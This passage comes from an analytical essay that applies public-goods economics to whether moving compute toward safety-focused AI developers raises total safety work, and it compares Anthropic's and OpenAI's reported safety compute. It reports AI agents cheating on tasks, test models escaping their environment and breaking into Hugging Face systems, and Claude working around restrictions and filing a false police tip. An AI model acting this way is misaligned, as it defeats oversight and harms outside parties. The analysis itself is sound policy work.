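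Such errors would do more harm where developers respond to each other. If A's automated research appeared to add 5 units of safety effort but added none, B might cut 5 real units in response. Chen and colleagues found some cheating even on measurable tasks, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance, and the researchers reported no methods that came from cheating.

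AI agents can also make capability research cheaper. In the model, the effect on safety effort depends on how readily a developer substitutes one kind of work for the other. With preferences like A's and B's, cheaper capability research does not change safety effort. A developer that switched more readily would move money out of safety, and total safety effort would fall. Chen and colleagues expect that safety work might improve more slowly than capability, because some faults appear only when an AI model works for days, and testing each fix also takes days.

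### When a developer values its own safety work

In the basic model A doesn't mind whether it or B does the safety work. People who give to charity often do mind. In Andreoni (1989), *Giving with Impure Altruism*, and again in Andreoni (1990), *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, donors also get a "warm glow" from their own gift, apart from the good that it does. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, a teaching page, sets out the three possible kinds of giver:

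- A pure altruist cares about its own consumption and the total.
- An egoist cares about its own consumption and its own gift.
- An impure altruist cares about all three.

Warr's theorem assumes pure altruists. Andreoni added warm glow to the model and proved that moving income from one giver to another raises total giving if and only if the recipient is the more altruistic of the two. Here, a giver is more "altruistic", roughly, the more closely it treats other people's gifts as a substitute for its own. Somebody who cares intensely about a cause but insists on doing the work personally counts as less altruistic than somebody who cares a little and is happy for others to do it. A developer's greater concern for safety therefore does not by itself show that shifting resources to it would raise total safety effort.

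The difference can reverse the result. Budgets are again 70 for A and 130 for B, with A giving 30 and B giving 10, but B now also values its own safety work. Only B's preferences change, and weights of 0.84 on its own spending, 0.12 on the total and 0.04 on its own safety effort produce the same starting point. If 5 units then move from B to A, B cuts its safety effort by only about 0.9, because it values the work itself, and the total rises from 40 to about 42.

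In the next case, B has its original preferences again, and A is now the one that values its own safety work, with weights of 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30. The starting point is the same. When 5 units move from B to A, A adds only about 2.7 units of safety effort, because it already does a lot of safety work for its own sake and spends part of the new money on capability. B, which cares only about the total, cuts about 3.3. The total falls to about 39.4, even though the money went to the developer that gives more to safety and values it more.

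It is unclear which of these cases is closer to the AI industry. A company that sincerely fears catastrophe should value a rival's safety work as much as its own, since both make the world equally safe. A less concerned company might do some safety work mainly to look responsible, and a rival's work would not help it do that. If so, the concerned developer is the more altruistic one in Andreoni's sense, and shifting resources toward it raises total safety effort.

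Yet a company that has built its reputation on safety and hired people who came to work on it has the strongest reasons to do the work itself, and would find it hard to close its safety teams because a rival had opened better ones. With the second set of preferences and a budget of 20, A would spend about 7 units on safety, while the original A spent nothing. That looks more like Anthropic in 2022, when it used its first Claude for safety research instead of selling it. Doing its own safety work makes a company look most committed, but it is also some evidence that total safety effort would gain less from a transfer to that company.

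If both developers are pure egoists, neither responds to what the other does, so the simple calculation that fails under neutrality is correct, and each unit moved from B to A adds 0.25 to total safety effort. A funder then needs to know only how each developer would use its next unit.

Equal altruism leaves total safety effort unchanged, but Faias and colleagues point out that only pure altruism also leaves everyone's private spending unchanged. A shift between two impure altruists could therefore leave total safety effort the same but change how much each spends on capability. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) observe in *Why Do People Give* that the best way to raise money for a cause depends on how far altruism and warm glow each motivate donors. A funder choosing between AI developers also needs to know this mix of motives, but has much less evidence about it.

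### When safety work also pays

Economists use the term joint products when one activity produces both a private and a public benefit. Safety work does this when it also helps a developer's sales or helps it avoid lawsuits. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) gave the idea an early formal treatment.

Neutrality can still hold when developers earn something from safety work. Suppose every unit that either developer spends on safety brings back 0.2 units in extra sales. Safety then has a net cost of 0.8 per unit for each developer, and total safety effort rises from 40 to 50. It stays at 50 when money moves between them, as long as both keep spending on safety. If only A earned the 0.2, the case would resemble one in which A's safety work was more effective.

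The shift is no longer neutral when the first units of safety work earn back more than they cost and later ones don't, which is the more realistic pattern. A chatbot that regularly insults its users won't sell, so some training to prevent this earns back many times its cost. Another year of research on how a model might deceive its makers probably doesn't earn back its cost. Suppose all 10 of B's units of safety work are profitable. If 5 units of budget move from B to A, B keeps its safety effort at 10, because cutting it would lose more in sales than it saved. A puts half of its gain into safety, so the total rises from 40 to 42.5.

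The ten faults in the study by Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much safety work might be of this kind. Three of them closely match problems that businesses have good reason to want fixed: inventing facts, leaking personal information and following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Another is power seeking, which in the study meant taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage. Customers have less reason to pay for a remedy for that unless it shows up in their own work.

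A company can lose no more than it is worth, but a catastrophe could do far more harm than that to the world. Fear of accidents therefore gives the company less reason to prevent a catastrophe than the total harm would justify.

How much safety work is profitable may also depend on a developer's size. If customers leave B for A, B has fewer sales to protect and might cut even safety work that had been profitable. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests costs about the same whether a million people use it or a billion, so B might have to shrink a lot before that work became unprofitable.

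Private benefits may not spread the burden of safety work evenly. Since Olson's work in the 1960s, economists have discussed the "exploitation hypothesis" that the parties with the most resources or the strongest interest carry a disproportionate share of the cost of a public good. Sandler and Buchholz showed that it can hold when contributors have different preferences and also benefit privately from their contributions, using military alliances and cross-border pollution as examples. Rivals could therefore do the safety work that helps sell their products and leave the rest to a safety-concerned developer.

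### When developers are large enough to move prices

Frontier developers are large buyers in small markets, so one developer's choices can change what the others pay. They hire from a limited pool of researchers, and five of them use a large part of the world's AI chips.

The most encouraging result so far, that moving money from a non-contributor to a contributor raises the total, comes from a model with one private good and may not hold when prices change. Faias and colleagues describe later work by Antonio Villanacci and Unal Zenginobuz with several private goods, whose prices respond to demand. In that work, moving money between contributors was still neutral, but moving it from non-contributors to contributors could raise or lower the total. Suppose that A and B use different kinds of chips. A spends part of its gain on the kind it uses, which drives up the price. If the price rises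 enough, A's larger budget buys less than its old one did, and A may cut back on safety too.

*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality can also fail among contributors, even identical ones, if they anticipate their own effect on prices. Capability research generally needs many chips, so if A moves money from capability to safety, it may free some chips for others to rent. That could lower the price of chips and make B's capability research cheaper. If A worries about this, it has a reason to do less safety work than it otherwise would. If A's safety work also needs many chips, the effect is weaker and might reverse. The theory doesn't predict a general direction for AI developers.

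Prices perhaps matter most in the market for safety researchers, because experienced ones take years to train. If their number is fixed for now, a richer A can hire more of them only by outbidding B, which raises salaries. Total spending on safety then goes up, but the same people do the same amount of work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an earlier experiment with AI agents, describes a field with more promising ideas than human researchers to pursue them. If agents at $4 an hour can do a growing part of the work, a developer will be able to expand its safety research by renting chips, without hiring anyone away from its rivals.

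## Does it matter which kind of safety is counted?

Warr's theorem adds up what every developer contributes, which suits some kinds of safety work better than others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three rules by which individual efforts can combine into a shared result. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with the defence of a city:

- Sum: one wall protects the city, and its strength depends on the builders' combined work.
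- Weakest link: the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as its lowest point.
- Best shot: there are several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Published safety research follows the sum rule when findings accumulate, as when each developer adds new tests to a shared collection, and the best-shot rule when one good method makes the others unnecessary. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggest that advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) might follow the best-shot rule.

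In a loss of control, an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. Preventing this is a weakest-link problem if any one developer's system could cause it. Safeguards on a developer's own models don't fit any of the three rules exactly, because they protect people in proportion to how much those models are used.

The same programme can fall under different rules at different stages. *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999) treats vaccine development as best shot and immunisation as weakest link, since one laboratory can make the discovery but infection persists wherever people go unvaccinated. Similarly, a safety method needs only one inventor, but every developer has to apply it. Application may be the harder part at present, since existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, according to *The 2026 Singapore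 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Moving the same money under each rule

Return to A and B, with 200 units between them. Working alone, A would spend half of its budget on safety and B a quarter. The table gives the level of protection that results under each rule:

| A's budget | B's budget | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot, A does the work | Best shot, B does the work |
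|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 130 | 40 | 32.5 | 35 | 32.5 |
| 75 | 125 | 40 | 31.3 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 120 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 | A takes over |

Under the weakest-link rule, neither developer gains by spending more on safety than the other, so each matches the other up to the level it would choose for itself. With budgets of 70 and 130, A is willing to spend up to 35 and B up to 32.5, so both spend 32.5. If 5 units move from B to A, B's limit drops to 31.3 and protection falls. Protection is highest when B's budget is twice A's, because B is willing to spend only half as large a fraction of its budget on safety. The developer that cares less about catastrophe should then have the larger budget, contrary to the argument for cautious leadership.

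If A were rich enough, it would want to give B money. With budgets of 150 for A and 50 for B, protection is 12.5. If A gave B 30 units unconditionally, protection would rise to 20, and A would be better off by its own standards despite having less to spend on itself. Jayaraman and Kanbur proved that such gifts can benefit both sides when they have identical preferences. They add that the giver would get more for its money by tying the gift to the shared purpose, if it could enforce the contract.

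Under the best-shot rule, the smaller of two efforts is wasted, so only one developer, either A or B, does the safety work. Moving money from B to A raises protection if A is doing that work and lowers it if B is. Once A has the larger budget, it would rather do the work itself than accept the level of protection B would provide. A funder who expects a single breakthrough therefore has a reason to concentrate resources, but first has to know which developer is pursuing it.

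The weakest-link figures are upper limits. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that any lower level is also an equilibrium as long as everyone matches it. If A and B both stop at 10, neither gains by going to 11 alone. Cornes and Hartley report that experiments have not borne out Hirshleifer's expectation that people would settle on the best of these outcomes. Players may do better when they move in turn, since the first can choose a high level and expect the second to match it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players move in turn and strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under best shot.

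Many real cases lie between the sum and the weakest link, where everyone's effort counts but the lowest effort counts most. Cornes and Hartley found that in these cases a contributor may do more when the total rises, because its own effort has become more productive. If safety worked like this, A's extra effort could lead B to do more instead of cutting back.

In Varian's own version of the model, each party's effort depends on how much it would lose from a failure and how much its precautions cost, not on its budget. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the weakest-link level. If that describes large companies better, moving money from B to A does nothing, but raising B's losses from an accident would help. Varian also shows that making parties pay for the damage is generally not enough in the weakest-link case. A court has to set a standard of care and penalise whoever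 falls short.

### Safeguards that protect in proportion to use

Suppose A's models cause harm in 1% of uses and B's in 5%. These rates are invented, though tests do find differences between developers' models. If A has 40% of the market, the average rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%. If A's share rises to 60%, the average falls to 2.6%, even though nobody has done new safety research and neither developer's models have changed. The gain comes entirely from people using a safer product, so B cannot cancel it by relying on A's work. With the original shares, B would have to cut its rate from 5% to about 3.7% to lower the average by the same amount.

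This is the most favourable case for moving market share, but it requires A's new customers to come from B. Suppose that 100 uses, 40 of A and 60 of B, cause 3.4 harms. If A then adds 20 uses by people who had not used AI before, the average rate falls from 3.4% to 3.0%, but the number of harms rises to 3.6.

The effect also depends on which customers move. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try several models and use whichever one complies. Suppose people like this cause all the harm from B's models, and 20 harmless uses move to A. B's models still cause 3 harms, now out of 40 uses instead of 60, so B's rate rises to 7.5% while the overall average stays at 3.4%. A's growing share would look like a success and B would look worse, although nobody would be safer. Safeguards against accidents and everyday errors therefore fit the proportional rule fairly well, while safeguards against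 determined attackers are closer to the weakest link.

### A catastrophe that any one developer could cause

Now suppose that A's and B's systems have a 1% and 5% chance, respectively, of escaping control over some period, and that either escape would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the two events are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05%, so the risk of catastrophe is 5.95%. Market share does not enter this calculation, so B is as dangerous with 40% of customers as with 60%, provided that it can still build the system.

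Whether the two risks are independent matters little here. If A's system escaped only in circumstances where B's did too, perhaps because both relied on the same flawed method, the risk of at least one escape would be 5%. If the two systems never both escaped, it would be 6%.

The shift does reduce this risk, from 5.95% to 1%, if it leaves B without the means to build a dangerous system. A transfer that stops just short of that point does not reduce the risk, and one that only delays B postpones the danger. The shift raises the risk from 5% to 5.95% if it gives A the means to build such a system for the first time. Whether more compute for A slows B down or speeds it up depends on how the two compete.

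Under these assumptions, safety work at B reduces total risk far more than safety work at A. Halving A's risk lowers the total to about 5.5%, while halving B's lowers it to about 3.5%. Even a careful developer adds some risk by being at the frontier. To offset the risk it adds, A has to lower B's risk from 5% to about 4%, whether by sharing methods, setting an example or supporting regulation. Five developers as careful as A would together pose a risk of 4.9%, nearly as much as B alone.

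Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that when several people can each take a drastic step, and each judges its safety imperfectly, having more of them makes it more likely that someone will go ahead by mistake, even if they all want the best for everyone. Economists and philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It suggests that the number of developers who can build a dangerous system may matter as much as how concerned they are about safety.

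Companies also share a reputation, which one careless company can ruin. Trout's main example is American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plant owners realised that another accident anywhere would hurt them all, so they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and issue report cards. Trout considers this unusually effective self-regulation, helped by a federal regulator that could revoke licences. The owners dealt with a weakest-link problem by raising standards at the worst plants, without giving the most careful operator a larger share of the electricity market.

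### When safety knowledge reaches rivals

A's research makes B's models safer only if B can learn of it and use it. Trout cites economists' consistent finding that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as ideas, than for tangible ones, such as machines or buildings. Most safety research is intangible. Because of these spillovers, Trout expects developers to do too little exploratory safety research. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that patents and other restrictions may delay the spread of a safety technique, but that it eventually influences practice across the field.

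Companies publish enough of their research for it to be widely read. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted citations to work on the safety and reliability of generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by Google DeepMind, each had far more citations than the leading academic institutions. Citations show that other researchers know of the work, but not that rival companies use it in their products.

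Developers have two main reasons to withhold safety knowledge, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Some details could help people misuse AI, and others are trade secrets. The paper proposes that developers publish their evidence even when they withhold their methods, much as drug companies publish trial protocols but not how to make the drug. That would let outsiders check A's claims. It would help B less than publishing the methods would, because B would learn that a technique works but not how to carry it out.

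Developers are likely to be most secretive about safety work that also improves their products. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms among the safety work that developers can separate from capability. They regard reliability improvements and alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intend, as closely tied to capability. A developer that shares work of this second kind may help a rival build a better model as well as a safer one.

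Companies can share some knowledge directly with each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models. Each company could learn about faults in its own models without the other having to publish its tests. The paper also recommends that companies tell one another about accidents and near misses.

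Even free access to a safety method may not be enough for another company to benefit from it. Jayaraman and Kanbur ask whether medical research suits the recipient's needs and whether the recipient is able to use it. Similarly, a safety method designed for A's models may not work on B's, and a company that has cut its safety team may have nobody left to adapt it.

How much knowledge spreads changes what a transfer does. Suppose that A and B each care about the safety of their own models, and that each can use all, half or none of the other's research. The table shows what happens when 5 units move from B to A, starting from budgets of 70 and 130:

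| Share of a rival's research that each can use | Total safety effort | Safety of A's models | Safety of B's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 → 40 | 40 → 40 | 40 → 40 |
| Half | 51.0 → 51.7 | 40.3 → 42.2 | 36.2 → 35.3 |
| None | 67.5 → 68.8 | 35 → 37.5 | 32.5 → 31.3 |

If A and B share all their safety work, Warr's result holds. If they share only some of it or none, the transfer raises total safety effort but makes B's models less safe, because B cuts its own work and cannot fully replace it with A's. That is a bad tradeoff if B's models are the most likely source of a catastrophe.

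Total effort is also a misleading measure of safety here. The two developers spend the most when they share nothing, because neither can rely on the other, but their models are both less safe than when they spend 40 and share everything.

### When developers fund different kinds of safety

Warr's proof covered a single public good. Developers could instead disagree about which danger deserves attention, with one worrying mostly about loss of control and another about misuse. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, worked through a case of this sort. Translated to AI, A values research on loss of control twice as much as research on misuse, B has the reverse preference, and both kinds of research benefit everyone. With 90 units between them, the results are:

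| A's budget | B's budget | Research on loss of control | Research on misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 21.3 | 42.5 | 63.8 |
| 10 to 30 | 80 to 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 45 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 60 to 80 | 30 to 10 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 85 | 5 | 42.5 | 21.3 | 63.8 |

When A has between 10 and 30 units, it funds only research on loss of control, while B funds both kinds. A transfer from B to A is then neutral, because A does more research on loss of control, B does less by the same amount, and research on misuse stays the same. For a transfer to be neutral, the two developers need to have only one kind of research in common.

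Between 30 and 60 units, each developer funds only its favourite kind of safety research. Moving 3 units from B to A now adds 2 units of research on loss of control and removes 2 from research on misuse. The total remains 60 only because both developers happen to put two-thirds of their money into safety. Even with the total unchanged, the transfer could lower catastrophe risk considerably if loss of control is the greater danger, or raise it if misuse is.

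Specialised developers can still be linked through others. Suppose A funds only research on loss of control, B funds only research on misuse, and C funds both. If 5 units move from B to A, B cuts research on misuse by 5 and A adds 5 to research on loss of control. C then moves 5 units of its own from loss of control to misuse, which restores both totals. Cornes and Itaya proved that neutrality holds along any chain of this kind, as long as the transfer is small enough to leave every link in place. *Should Income Inequality be Praised?* (Itaya and Mizushima, 2016) lists eight patterns of giving for two people and two public goods. In four of them, the two people give to at least one good in common, so small transfers between them are neutral.

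Some evidence suggests that the leading AI companies are linked in this way. In the citation counts, their influence came mostly from the same two areas, alignment and testing models before release. If several of them fund that work beyond the point where it pays for itself, moving money from one to another would mainly change who does it. The recipient would not expand even the safety research that it alone pursues, because it was already funding as much of that as it wanted to. However, citations are only a rough guide to where companies overlap, and they do not measure how much each company would cut if another did more.

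## Do developers who say they are concerned spend more on safety?

The argument for cautious leadership depends on the assumption that a concerned developer would devote a larger share of any additional compute to safety than its rivals would, whichever kind of safety is counted. Testing this requires estimates of that share for both the developer that gains compute and the one that loses it. Anthropic has published an estimate for itself, and reporters have pieced together how much compute OpenAI gave its best-known safety team. Neither figure applies to Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI, so a claim about moving compute away from those companies needs separate evidence.

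### What Anthropic's 6% covers

Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders can check it. The company calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

The 6% is safety's share of all Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026. In the same week, safety work used about 12% of the compute for R&D that AI models carried out, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The higher figure makes sense if large training runs, which are capability research, use much of the rest of the R&D compute.

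Anthropic considers 6% a conservative estimate because it did not count work that makes models both safer and stronger, or a separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team that studies the inner workings of models might employ many people and use few chips, so safety could make up a larger share of a developer's salaries than of its compute.

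Leaving out the mixed work makes the figure more useful for testing the premise, since even an unconcerned developer would do some of that work. But the figure also leaves out the classifiers, which makes it less useful, because a company that screens every conversation for bioweapon questions pays for it each time and probably wins few customers by doing so.

A developer's reported safety compute can depend as much on the definition as on how the developer uses its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for standard disclosures, describes an invented developer that puts 64% of all its compute into research with any effect on capability, 4% into other research and 4% into safeguard classifiers. The other research is then 5.9% of its R&D compute, close to Anthropic's figure. Counting the classifiers as safety compute too would double the developer's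 total without changing anything it does.

Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and says that comparisons between companies still need a common method and independent checks. For example, a competitor that counted mixed work as safety work could report 10% while doing less safety work than Anthropic.

A larger safety share also doesn't necessarily mean more spending on safety. If about 4% of Anthropic's compute went to safety throughout the first half of 2026, that compute cost roughly $360 million. A rival with twice the compute budget would spend the same amount with a safety share of 2%.

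### What became of OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team's work who said it never got that compute. According to Quartz's summary of the reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

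A later *New Yorker* investigation found that the team received 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. Kahn relied on unnamed sources, and the two investigations may have drawn on some of the same people, but both found that the company fell far short of what it had promised.

The wording of the promise also mattered, because it committed OpenAI to a fixed amount of compute rather than a share of a growing total. Suppose that OpenAI's compute in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company reserved 20 of those units each year for the team. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. If its compute had grown as fast, the team's share would have fallen from 20% to 6.7% after one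 year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% by the summer of 2026, even if OpenAI had kept its promise.

OpenAI fell short even on this narrow reading. When it disbanded the team ten months after the announcement, 20 units would still have been about 8% of its total compute. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI already had in July 2023. Although it committed a high share of that compute, it committed none of the additional compute that a funder or a new customer would provide.

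OpenAI has since accepted other costs for safety. In August 2026, it said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that work used a tenth of the company's compute, the monitoring would add about 2% to the total. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

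The company also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. No measure of safety share would include these delays, although they may have cost more than the monitoring did. Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down.

A pause is ambiguous evidence of concern, though, because a company with better safeguards might have had less reason to stop. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety rules.

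These percentages measure different things:

| Figure | Developer and date | Share of what | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Anthropic, July 2026 | Compute used for AI R&D | Safety research that does not also advance capability |
| 12% | Anthropic, July 2026 | Compute for R&D work done by AI | The same |
| 20%, promised | OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured by that date, over four years | Control of highly capable AI |
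| 1–2%, reported | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Compute | The Superalignment team |
| 20%, added | OpenAI, August 2026 | Compute cost of the work covered | Monitoring |

The reported 1–2% is lower than Anthropic's 6%, which fits the premise. But it covers one team at OpenAI more than two years earlier, and other people at the company also did safety work, so it doesn't show what OpenAI spends now.

### From the average to the next unit

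The earlier estimate that moving 100 units from B to A adds 4 units of safety effort assumed marginal safety shares of 6% for A, the concerned developer, and 2% for B, its rival. Anthropic's 6% is an average over everything it was running in one week, most of which it would have run anyway.

A second estimate by the same method would give some idea of the marginal share. Suppose that A starts with 1,000 units of research compute, of which 60 go to safety, and has 4,000 units a year later. The table shows how much of the new compute went to safety, depending on A's share at the end of the year:

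| A's safety share a year later | Safety compute | Share of the 3,000 new units that went to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 320 | 8.7% |
| 6% | 240 | 6.0% |
| 4% | 160 | 3.3% |
| 2.5% | 100 | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 60 | 0% |

If A's share fell to 2.5%, a rival that puts 2% of all its compute into safety would have put more of those 3,000 units into safety than A did, even though A's higher overall share would make it look more careful. The calculation is only a guide, since a developer's priorities can change over a year for reasons unrelated to growth.

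The marginal share could plausibly be higher or lower than the average. It could be lower because a fast-growing company may get chips sooner than it finds people who know how to use them for safety research, while a larger training run can use almost any number of chips. It could be higher because AI agents are taking over more of the research, and safety's share of the compute for that kind of work was twice as large. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If safety remains 12% of the work that AI carries out, its share of all research compute could rise as that work expands.

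Persuading a developer to spend a larger share of its research compute on safety can add as much safety effort as a large transfer of compute from another developer. If A has 1,000 units of research compute, raising its safety share from 6% to 6.4% adds 4 units of safety effort, the same as moving 100 units from B to A.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Applying that share to compute would raise A's safety compute from 60 units to about 333. Getting the same increase by transferring compute from B to A would require moving about 6,800 units, nearly seven times A's total research compute.

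### Where the rest of the compute goes

By Gan's reading of the filing Anthropic made ahead of its stock market listing, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and then at least 73%, went to research, model development, the company's own use of its models, and free users. Some of this money went to safety, but the filing does not separate the uses enough to show how much went to research.

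Moving compute from OpenAI to Anthropic could increase capability research, because Anthropic is estimated to use a larger share of its compute for R&D rather than for serving customers. Gan cites estimates that R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's. Suppose that 100 units of compute, for all purposes, move from OpenAI to Anthropic, and that Anthropic's 6% safety share in July 2026 also applied in 2025. Anthropic would use 60 units for R&D, 3.6 of them for safety and 56.4 for capability research. OpenAI would have used 50 units for R&D, and so at most 50 for capability research.

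The transfer would then add at most 3.6 units of safety effort and at least 6.4 units of capability research, and leave 10 fewer units to serve customers. A developer can therefore have a higher safety share than another and still do more capability research with each unit it receives.

This result depends heavily on the year. By one estimate, R&D made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. With that figure, the same transfer would probably reduce capability research. Companies may also define R&D differently in their accounts.

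Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so it can switch chips between research and serving customers. It also says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Safety research therefore costs Anthropic more than the rent on the chips, because it could have sold the same capacity to customers. The safety share of compute measured in one July week could fall the next week if sales were strong.

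Gan mainly examines where extra safety compute should come from. The paper models a single developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. In the main scenario, raising the safety share to 14.8% by taking compute from serving customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Gan based the scenario on judgments about risk and does not present these numbers as estimates of the real danger.

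In the main version of that model, giving a careful developer more compute doesn't by itself make it learn about safety faster, because how fast it learns depends on the share of its compute that goes to safety research, not the amount. If A's compute doubled and its safety share stayed at 6%, its capability research would speed up but it would learn about safety no faster. Gan also considers a version in which a developer learns faster when it uses more compute for safety research. Which version is more accurate probably depends on whether safety research is limited more by compute or by good ideas.

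Under the rule Gan derives from the model, Anthropic would do better to take additional safety compute from capability research than from customers if that research uses more than about 64% of its compute. Anthropic's figure of at least 73% is above that threshold, but it includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

### How the models behave

A large safety budget does not guarantee safe models, and customers have to choose between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

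| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking does not match the developers' reputations for safety. Anthropic's model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. The widest gap in the table is between OpenAI's model and one of Google's, but another Google model came third.

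If these rates held in ordinary use, moving 100 tasks from Gemini 4 Neon to Claude Fable 5.2 would prevent about 4 cases of cheating, while moving them from GPT-6.2 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 would add about 3. Moving them from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon, both Google models, would prevent about 55. A buyer who wants less cheating would therefore do better to start by comparing individual models rather than companies.

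A model's rate of cheating is a weak indicator of its developer's concern about catastrophe, because businesses don't want agents that fake their work, so developers profit from preventing it. A low rate shows that a developer can fix this fault when it tries, but not that it would spend money to fix a fault that customers never notice.

Anthropic has published unflattering evidence about its own models. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

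The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

The company's safeguards against misuse by people also had gaps. Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors are a much smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the danger may have been slight. But a careful company failed for most of a year to notice that one of its most important safeguards was not running everywhere.

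Both disclosures came from Anthropic, which makes comparison with other companies harder. A developer that looks for its own failures and publishes them will seem less safe than one that does neither. A count of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of which developer is safer, unless outsiders examine all of them equally closely.

Outside evaluators have begun to look at two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

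It is unclear how independent such evaluators can be. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that people who work inside a company for a fraction of its staff's pay will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf also argues that the supervisors placed inside banks, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective only because they have government backing. OpenAI's rules for the pilot include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address the first objection but not the evaluators' lack of legal authority.

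### Does concern survive growth and a stock market listing?

According to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), Anthropic raised $107 billion in its listing, including a private placement of shares, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The investors expect a return, and many of them may not share the founders' worries. Managers will see how the market views their decisions every day in the share price.

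Some critics think commercial aims had taken priority before the listing. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals for slowing down AI all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what they would require of others.

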